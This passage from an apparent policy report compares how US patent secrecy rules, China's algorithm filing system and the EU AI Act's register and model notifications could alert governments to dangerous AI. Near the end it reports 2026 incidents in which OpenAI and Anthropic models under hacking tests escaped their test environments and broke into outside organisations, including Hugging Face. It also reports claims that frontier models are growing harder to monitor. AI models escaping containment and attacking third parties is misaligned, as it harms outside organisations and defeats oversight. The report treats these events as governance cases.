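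Other parts of the law reduce the reward for weapons work. Nobody can get a patent on an invention whose only use is in an atomic weapon, and a patent on any other invention does not cover its use in such a weapon. Before getting a patent on an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material, the applicant must state under oath how the invention was made and whether it arose under a contract with the Commission. The Commission then has 90 days to claim the patent for itself.

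Section 151 comes closer than anything in ordinary patent law to a filing designed to warn of a hazard. The duty applies to everyone, whether or not they want a patent. It depends on what the inventor knows about the invention's use, and the description goes to an office with the expertise to understand it. But the duty relies on honesty, because although the patent office can catch an applicant who fails to mention a nuclear use, section 151 gives the Commission no way to find an inventor who neither applies nor reports.

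### The cipher orders of 1978

The record is less encouraging for inventions with both civilian and military uses. In spring 1978, the patent office issued secrecy orders on two civilian inventions at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had applied for one on the Phasorphone, which scrambled voices to keep eavesdroppers from following telephone calls.

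Neither invention came from government research. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the secrecy order on his invention within about two months. Nicolai and his partners took their case to the press, and the NSA dropped the order on their invention later in the year.

The reviewers correctly recognised ciphers as a military concern, as they had been for centuries. But they misjudged civilian demand, as businesses were starting to send confidential data between computers and ordinary people wanted private telephone calls. They also overestimated what a secrecy order could achieve. University researchers were already publishing new ciphers, so suppressing two applications could not keep the field secret.

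Publicity corrected these mistakes, but an inventor with less support or nerve might have stayed silent. Truman's national emergency was also still keeping orders in force, so the NSA did not have to reconsider them each year for renewal. In 1980, a House subcommittee held hearings on the government's classification of private ideas, and the committee's report called the inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real".

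The list of sensitive subjects helps explain why such mistakes happen. Nestor describes the 1971 edition, the most recent released in usable form, which included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats. That edition also had a catch-all entry for weapons systems whose components would produce a unique result. The current list is classified, so an inventor can't check it before applying. The application form has a box for inventions that may fall under a secrecy order, but the regulation it refers to does not say what counts as a threat.

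### Could secrecy review catch a dangerous AI system?

Parts of this system would work well for monitoring AI. The defence agencies can meet Winter and Bullock's conditions for handling confidential reports, and they could read an application for a new AI method long before the public could.

No AI patent application is publicly known to have received a secrecy order. This is weak evidence that none has, because the orders are secret and the statistics don't break them down by technology. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders don't know how far invention secrecy extends. The 1971 and 2009 lists both included computers in their headings, and some of the Navy's recent orders may well cover software that uses machine learning to guide weapons.

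A secrecy order prevents publication, so none could have been in force on the OpenAI applications described earlier when the patent office published them. The orders issued in fiscal year 2024 did not cover any AI method that an American company had developed without government support, because no private inventor received one that year.

The main difficulty with applying secrecy review to AI is recognising dangerous inventions. Nuclear inventions involve particular materials and processes, and a trained reader can spot uranium enrichment in two minutes. A general-purpose model has no comparable identifying features, because the same training can help it write a school essay or break into a bank's network. A screener reading OpenAI's computer-use patent application would not learn which model the software runs on.

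Reviewers would do better with specialised systems. The subject is clear in an application for a model that designs toxins or finds flaws in software, and the government could add such subjects to its list. Reviewers would still face the problem of 1978, because a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can also help make medicines safer. A list broad enough to include every such model would send the agencies a great deal of ordinary drug research.

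The reporting duty in section 151 might work better for AI than the secrecy orders, because it does not depend on a patent. Congress could require anyone who has reason to believe that a model can give serious help in making a biological weapon to report it. This rule would cover developers who keep their methods as trade secrets, and it would rely on their own test results, which are better evidence of danger than a description of the method.

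Such a law would need a definition as clear as that of special nuclear material, and AI tests do not yet provide one. It would also need a deadline shorter than 180 days, because the length of task that models can complete grows nearly threefold in that time if it doubles every four months. A developer that avoided testing might have no reason to believe it had anything to report, which is a version of the disincentive that Kolt and colleagues identified.

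Secrecy is also the wrong remedy for many of the dangers of AI. It suits inventions that are dangerous because other people might copy them. A developer can keep its method secret and still do harm by releasing the model or using it internally. If the company runs the model on its own servers and sells only the answers, an order against disclosing the method might not affect the product.

Even where copying is the danger, an order may come too late. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, made secrecy orders less effective by widening the exceptions that let inventors disclose an invention before applying. She would narrow those exceptions for inventions under secrecy orders and give inventors better warning of what the government considers sensitive. AI researchers often publish their methods, and a secrecy order can't make a method secret again once people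 have read about it.

An AI company might also challenge an order in court. Nestor argues that orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional restraints on speech, citing the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) had raised the same possibility and found no sign that anyone had brought such a challenge. The Damnjanovics later made the argument in their lawsuit, but the case settled before a court ruled on it. A large AI developer could afford to keep litigating until a court ruled.

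In 2012, the patent office asked the public whether it should also withhold applications whose publication would damage the country's economic security. Later attempts in Congress to widen the Act failed. Under an economic-security rule, officials could suppress an efficient training method without finding it dangerous, just because foreign competitors would want it. Secrecy would also keep the method from outside researchers who might notice a hazard the reviewers had missed.

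## China: filing algorithms and generative AI services with the internet regulator

China requires companies to file documents about certain algorithms because of their possible effect on the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a website for these filings on 1 March 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The system is the oldest large compulsory filing system for AI. It first covered the algorithms behind news feeds and trending lists, and now also covers chatbots and image generators.

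### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm chooses what a user sees, such as the next video or the order of search results. The rules on these algorithms took effect on the day the website opened. They cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work, for example to delivery drivers. The CAC issued the rules jointly with the authorities for telecommunications, policing and market regulation. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) is an English translation.

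Only services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities" have to file. The provisions do not define these phrases, which seem to cover services that could sway what many people think or bring them together to act. A popular short-video app would qualify, while software that schedules shifts in a single factory presumably would not. The European Union's requirement to register AI systems instead depends on how risky a use is.

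A company must file within 10 working days of starting the service. It states its name, the form of the service, the field of application and the type of algorithm, and submits a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. It must report any later change within 10 working days and, if it closes the service, cancel the filing within 20.

The national or provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Incomplete documents are the only ground for refusal in the text. If the company and the office both take the full time allowed, the entry appears about eight weeks after people begin using the service. The company must display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published entry.

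Officials can assess an algorithm's security, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. Companies must keep network records and help with inspections. A company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The fine would hardly affect Tencent or Alibaba, but a suspension could. Officials can also cancel a filing obtained with false documents.

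### One entry: Weibo's trending list

The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found that most were a single page with six short answers. One covers the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network, which ranks the topics that are attracting attention. Weibo's description amounts to a formula:

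score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate

In an invented example, topic A scores 50, 30 and 20 on the three measures of popularity, with an interaction rate of 1.2, while topic B scores 60, 40 and 30, with a rate of 0.8. Topic A gets 120 (100 × 1.2) and topic B gets 104 (130 × 0.8), so A ranks higher even though people searched for, discussed and spread B more. The entry shows that interaction can outweigh popularity, but not how Weibo measures either. Sheehan and Du thought that an outsider could have more or less guessed the formula.

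The description makes the intended use clear enough but doesn't mention hazards, even though the 2022 provisions treat trending lists as sensitive. The provisions forbid companies to manipulate hot search terms, but also require them to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in hot searches. Because staff must be able to adjust the list, a formula made up entirely of popularity measures can't fully describe how it is produced.

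The public entry is only part of the filing. Sheehan and Du worked out more of its contents from screenshots in the user manual, which anyone could download from the registry's website.

| Part of the filing | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Short descriptions, such as how the algorithm operates | Everyone |
| Name and source of each data set used in training | Officials |
| Whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information | Officials |
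| The company's security self-assessment, uploaded as a file | Officials |
| Sections on the algorithm's strategy and on preventing risks | Probably officials only; the manual shows just the titles |

Sheehan and Du concluded that filing apparently did not give the government direct access to algorithms or their code, although some observers had thought it did. They could not tell what the self-assessments contained. Some of the first entries were for algorithms that detect and remove illegal content, so "security" may largely have meant control of public expression, though it could also have covered misuse of generative models or attacks on them.

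Sheehan and Du also doubted that the CAC could understand everything it received. According to one report they cite, ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the regulator. Still, they thought the registry would show officials where they lacked information and give them a basis for demanding more. They compared the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which many people dismissed as futile but officials gradually tightened until they worked.

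### Generative AI: testing before launch

China issued its measures on generative AI services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions.

On paper this added little, because the 2022 provisions already required a security assessment. So did rules from late 2022 on "deep synthesis" (largely AI-generated media), which also extended filing to the companies that supply the technology. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its ERNIE model as the provider of a consumer chatbot and another as a supplier to businesses.

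Filing practice changed much more than the text of the rules. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes two separate filings. It draws on official documents and on interviews in spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. A company first files its algorithm through the 2022 website, which is largely a formality. If it plans to offer a chatbot or image generator to the public, it then goes through a longer process for the model itself.

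For this second filing, the company submits documents that include:

- a security self-assessment;
- the service agreement for the model;
- its rules for labelling training data;
- a list of the keywords it blocks;
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model.

The company also creates test accounts so that the provincial office can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests to other organisations. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Contact with the regulator apparently continues after launch.

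Bit Wise warned that procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. The lawyers disagreed about whether a company starts the second filing itself or waits for the CAC to ask, and whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass documents on. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the full process for high-risk models.

Scholars also disagree about whether the process amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought regulators treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's account of the testing supports Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A company can't formally fail, but it can be stuck in testing and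 adjustment for a long time. Because the CAC publishes only successful filings, outsiders can't tell how often this happens. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had completed the process. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

### Growth and enforcement through 2026

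The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It counts services that have completed the national filing separately from applications that call an already filed model, which only have to register with a local office. Earlier figures come from Bit Wise for August 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the end of 2025, Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") for April 2026, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) for August 2026. The figures for the end of 2024 are MLex's end-of-2025 totals minus the additions it reports for that year.

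| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. These figures don't equal the number of AI models or companies in China, as ABC Color points out. They also exclude the older registry of recommendation algorithms, for which the notice gives no total.

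The list has also come to include more kinds of service. In July 2026 the regulator announced that seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, in a notice that Sina republished as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). By November, Apple Intelligence had also completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A company may therefore have to file again when it offers the same service on a new kind of device. The September and October filings also included one service that imitates human conversation and companionship, a category that has had its own rules since July.

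According to Mondaq's guide, a company registering an application locally has to identify who runs it, which model it calls, what it offers and how it handles security. A full filing requires more detail about the model's origin, its training data, what the service can do and how the company controls content and risk. A company that only writes prompts for a filed model, or connects it to a database, normally needs only local registration. If it substantially retrains the model, it may need a full filing, but no public rule specifies how much retraining triggers one.

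Enforcement became more visible in 2026. In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI applications, and its first targets included companies that had not filed. By July, in the campaign's first stage, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to etnet's news report *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the two lists in October. The published total combines unfiled products with those that had other faults, such as weak content filters or missing labels on AI-generated material, so it doesn't show how many companies had avoided filing. Huawei also began checking for filings in its app store, which makes unfiled products harder to distribute.

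These developments mostly match Sheehan and Du's prediction that a registry collecting little information could become the basis for closer control. In 2022, officials received a short description of a service after its launch, but by 2024 they could try out a chatbot before its public release.

### What the CAC learns about severe hazards

The CAC knows who offers most public chatbots in China, which is more than many governments know about their own markets. Local registration also links each application to its underlying model. If officials discovered that a model gave useful help with cyberattacks, they could look up the registered applications that use it and contact the companies running them, without waiting for each company to notice the problem.

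Another advantage of direct testing is that it gives officials evidence that does not depend entirely on what the developer reports, and they can delay a launch if they dislike the results. Bit Wise suggested that a licensing system of this kind could become a powerful tool for governing the risks of future frontier models. The CAC would already have the test accounts, the testers and the power to withhold acceptance, so it would mainly need to add different tests.

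The existing tests seem to be mainly for controlling content. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security would be central, and the 2023 measures require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values". The blocked-keyword list shows which words a company suppresses, but officials can learn little from it about what the model could do if someone got around the filter. None of the documents that Bit Wise lists is specifically about dangerous capabilities, and neither these documents nor the 2022 fields include training compute. The self-assessments may discuss misuse in biology or computer security, but they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check.

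A rule based on influence over public opinion can also miss dangerous systems. A model that designs proteins for a few laboratories might have great potential for misuse but not have to file, because it has no influence over public opinion, while a popular horoscope chatbot would have to. The gap may be narrower in practice, since Bit Wise reports that, according to some industry insiders, officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and sometimes include products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise also suggests that companies might turn to business customers, or launch abroad first, to avoid the filing delay. If they launched abroad first, foreign users could have a Chinese model before Chinese officials had tested it.

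Internal use is the largest gap. According to Mondaq's guide, the 2023 measures do not cover research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China or, in principle, tools available only to its own staff. A Chinese developer could train a frontier model and use it for months to write code and run experiments without filing anything under the measures. Officials would first see the model when the company prepared a public version. The guide's test for when a company must file again has a similar weakness. It depends mainly on changes to the model itself, so a company might not have to file again after the drift that Kwon and Casper describe, which can come from new tools.

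Other Chinese rules fill some of these gaps. Mondaq's review of AI governance in 2025, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, describes a guide to responding to generative AI security incidents that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025. Under the guide, providers should immediately report certain serious incidents to the authorities, including those that affect more than 10,000 users or happen five times in 24 hours. Its examples of serious incidents are grave violations of core socialist values and large data leaks. An AI agent that broke into another company's network could perhaps qualify under a looser criterion, possible harm to society, but the guide was evidently written for other problems.

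The same review mentions a draft that the industry ministry and other departments published in August 2025. It would require outside experts to review the ethics of research on highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems that merge humans with machines, and systems that steer public opinion. Because the draft applies to research, an ethics review could take place before a project had any service to file.

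Officials seem to care about misuse beyond forbidden speech. In its report on the 2026 campaign, etnet says that the developer MiniMax had been detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its model. But this came up as an example of good conduct by a company, not as something the CAC had learned from a filing. The review of 2025 found that penalties nationwide were mostly for content security failures and failure to file. Human Rights in China, a campaigning group critical of the government, argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run. This pressure gives developers good reason to put their effort into passing the political tests.

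*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the report of a World Internet Conference project led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. For public services, the CAC's test accounts would be a natural way to run such tests. But the report also says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood, so the regulator might not know what to test for.

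China would probably need new legislation to test models that companies do not release. Its economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on a national AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

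## European Union: the register of systems and the notification of large models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, created two filing requirements. Companies that offer AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring staff or guarding borders, must enter each system in a register before anyone uses it. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, as measured by the computation behind them, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose AI Office supervises those models.

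In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus removed two fields from the register and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change the notification duty.

### What goes into the register

Article 49 of the amended AI Act, published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) to register itself and the system before the system goes on sale or into service. The duty covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Systems that help run roads or supplies of water, gas and electricity go into national registers instead. Chinese companies, by comparison, have ten working days after launch to file a recommendation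 algorithm.

Public authorities must also register their own use of a system. Private users have no such duty, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database. A town council would therefore have to register its use of software that ranks job applicants, but a supermarket chain using the same software would not. The council's entry would include a summary of its assessment of how the system affects people's fundamental rights. In November 2026 the Commission was consulting on a template for these assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

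Annex VIII lists the fields. The table compares what a provider must enter for an ordinary high-risk system, a system it has judged not to be high-risk, and a high-risk system used in policing, migration or border control.

| Information | High-risk system | Judged not high-risk | Police, migration or border system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and how the system works, in brief | Yes | No | No |
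| Legal ground for treating it as not high-risk | Does not apply | Yes | Does not apply |
| Certificate from an independent assessor, if the system needs one | Yes | No | No |
| Provider's declaration that the system meets the rules | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU countries where it is available | Yes | No | Yes |

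Intended purpose is the only substantive item that every provider has to supply. An official could search by purpose to find companies that sell software for monitoring students during exams, because Article 71 requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The entry has no field specifically for hazards. The instructions for use come closest, since the Act requires them to cover foreseeable risks. Article 49 does not require anyone to approve an entry before the system goes on sale, so the accuracy of the description depends on the provider.

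Entries for policing, migration and border control, where a mistake can lead to an arrest or a deportation, go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. They omit the instructions for use and the description of how the system works, so even officials with access see less about these systems than the public sees about hiring software. They would have to get the rest from the provider or the police force. Authorities that use such systems also leave out the summary of their rights assessment.

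### Providers who classify their own systems

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6 gives four grounds for this conclusion. The system may be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
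- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

All four grounds depend on what the system is intended to do. A program that converts job applications into a common format would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. A program that predicts which applicants will stay longest would not, because it profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that profile people as high-risk. Cases in between are harder to classify, such as a tool that writes a one-paragraph summary of each applicant. The provider might describe them as preparation for the recruiter's decision, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the summaries.

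The provider must write down its reasoning before the launch, show it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system. The Commission wanted the Omnibus to delete the registration duty. *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, but that civil society groups and some legislators thought it could open a loophole in enforcement. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the duty in a simplified form, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

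The simplification removed the short summary of the provider's grounds for its conclusion and the list of countries where the system was available. Both fields are in the original annex, which the civil liberties group Statewatch reproduces in *Annex II*. A provider now only has to name which of the four grounds it relies on, and providers of police or border systems do not have to do even that.

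Keeping the duty still mattered, because without it an authority would have had no list of exempted systems and no obvious reason to ask any particular company for its reasoning. Officials can look for entries whose stated purpose sounds riskier than the claimed ground for exemption suggests, and demand the documents. This check misses any system that its provider decides is outside Annex III altogether, because the provider then has nothing to register.

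The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines on these judgements by 2 February 2026. It published the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) in May.

### A register without a clear starting date

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The database will not open until the second half of 2027, as Henning (2026) reported in Euractiv's *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*.

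Henning also noticed a drafting flaw. The Omnibus did not change the date of the separate article that creates the duty to register, which could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026 in a database that did not yet exist. Under the Commission's timeline, the duties on Annex III systems apply from December 2027, and it is hard to see how an authority could punish anyone for failing to register sooner.

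The delay could also leave gaps in the register, because systems already on the market when the rules start are largely exempt. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Tech Policy Press, in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that this rewards companies for launching early, especially with riskier systems, which carry the most obligations. If companies do so, the register will be least complete for the riskier systems, which officials most need to know about.

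### Notifying the Commission of a large model

Since 2 August 2025, the notification duty has applied to general-purpose models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission estimated in its questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, well above the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing alone. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

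Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can bring the deadline forward by months. According to Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power well in advance, so they can know early that a model will meet the threshold.

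In an invented example, a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Training will start on 1 April, on chips that together perform 5 × 10^23 operations a day.

- Length of the run: (5 × 10^25) ÷ (5 × 10^23) = 100 days, ending on 9 July
- Day on which it crosses the threshold: 10^25 ÷ (5 × 10^23) = day 20, or 20 April
- Deadline counted from the decision: 15 March
- Deadline counted from the crossing: 4 May

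The Commission would learn of the model 17 days before training began if notified on the earlier date, and still two months before training finished if notified on the later one. A developer that wanted to wait could say its plans were unsettled in March, and an official would have trouble proving otherwise. Even so, patent offices and Chinese regulators are unlikely to learn of a particular model this early.

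A notice filed before training can't contain much. It must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, mostly a figure for computation. Article 52 does not require the developer to state what the model is meant to do, who will use it or what safeguards are planned, and the developer has no test results to send yet. Officials learn from the notice whom to watch and roughly when a new model will be ready.

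The provider can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, for instance because an inefficient method used up the computation without producing a capable model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider did not report, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new evidence.

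The number of notifications so far is hard to establish. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain how to submit a notice but don't give the number received. The AI Office appears to know who the main providers are, because it sent them extra questions in August 2026, but it could have learned their names from either notifications or the press.

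### What the code of practice adds

Once the Commission treats a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must test it (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to openly released models, as the news site Arab48 notes. Providers keep most of the resulting paperwork themselves. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they draw up technical documentation, including details of how they developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request.

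Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, companies provide more of this information without being asked. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Its safety and security chapter commits them to sending the AI Office a framework for handling severe risks in general and a model report on each model. Companies that have not signed must instead report how they intend to comply. Companies submit all of these documents, along with the notifications and incident reports, through a confidential online platform.

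Model reports are much closer than notifications to what a safety regulator needs, but they are the developer's own account. In November 2026 several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, such as how much computation they used and how their models scored in tests. Checking the computation figures also matters for notification, since a developer that understated its computation might never appear on the Commission's list.

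### One purpose for a model with many uses

The register suits tools that do one job. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from a system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider". Under the Omnibus, a component likewise counts as a safety component only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger.

A large language model has no single purpose. Its developer could truthfully describe it as answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer, which would cover both planning a school timetable and hacking into a bank. The model itself does not go into the register. An entry is required only when somebody offers or adapts a system for a listed use. If an employer sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the Act can treat the employer as the provider and require it to register. The employer may not realise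 this, and the chatbot's developer may never learn that it is being used this way.

A statement of purpose would leave out some events. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an isolated environment. The models got round its protections, exploited an unknown flaw in internal software to reach the internet, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. An honest description of the tests' purpose, filed in June, would not have warned anyone at Hugging Face, but results from earlier tests of the models' hacking ability might have.

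In one area, European law now covers more than a system's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* in The Brussels Times. The Omnibus applies the ban to systems intended for this use and to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by calling its product a photo editor. The register has no comparable question about foreseeable misuse.

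### Enforcement and the first requests

For the first year of the notification duty, the Commission had no power to enforce it and expected providers to cooperate informally. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher amount applies, so a company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined €600 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

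The Commission can also demand documents. Under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible if its lawyers send something incomplete or misleading.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had reported the requests by 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

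One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or had not answered informal questions.

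The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which may have caused some confusion. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system the office supervises, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91 and are binding. Euractiv reported that in practice the Commission would send a second request if a company didn't reply, and a company that ignored that one too could face a fine.

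### Why the Commission had to ask

To some extent, the requests show the Act working as its drafters intended. Companies keep most technical documentation until someone asks for it, so the AI Office has to ask. Virkkunen also said that the safety requests left out some providers that the Commission had been in close contact with for months. The AI Office may have needed the safety requests mainly for companies that had told it little.

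The copyright requests point to a more basic failure to comply. The law required companies to publish a summary of their training data, and more than 30 either had not done so or would not discuss it. Publishing this summary is much easier than assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If so many companies neglected the easier task, officials have reason to doubt that they have received every notification and incident report.

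The follow-up to the summer's incidents is the most informative case. Euractiv had earlier reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission wrote to both companies in October. The Commission had sent each company two requests by late November, and KultureGeek reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

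The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected organisations in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. At least one incident notification had alerted officials to a problem, but even after a summer of press coverage they lacked a reliable count of incidents and needed binding requests to find out how large the problem was.

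The Commission does not intend to rely on written answers indefinitely. It is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, etailment reported in *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also drafted procedures for evaluating models with independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A panel of 60 scientists advises it, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, Verdict reported in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because they can report what a company has left out of its filings.

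In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any case may depend on how far the Act covers a developer's internal tests, during which the incidents happened. A clause of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the companies successfully argued that the exemption covered their tests, the Commission could still learn of a model before its training ended, but it would have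 little power over how the developer tested it before release.

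## United States, 2023 to 2026: the federal rule on reporting planned training runs

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US Commerce Department was under orders to ask companies about their planned training runs. In 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required companies to report these runs up to six months in advance. By comparison, the European Commission may learn of a large model a few weeks before its training starts.

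### Section 4.2 of the 2023 order

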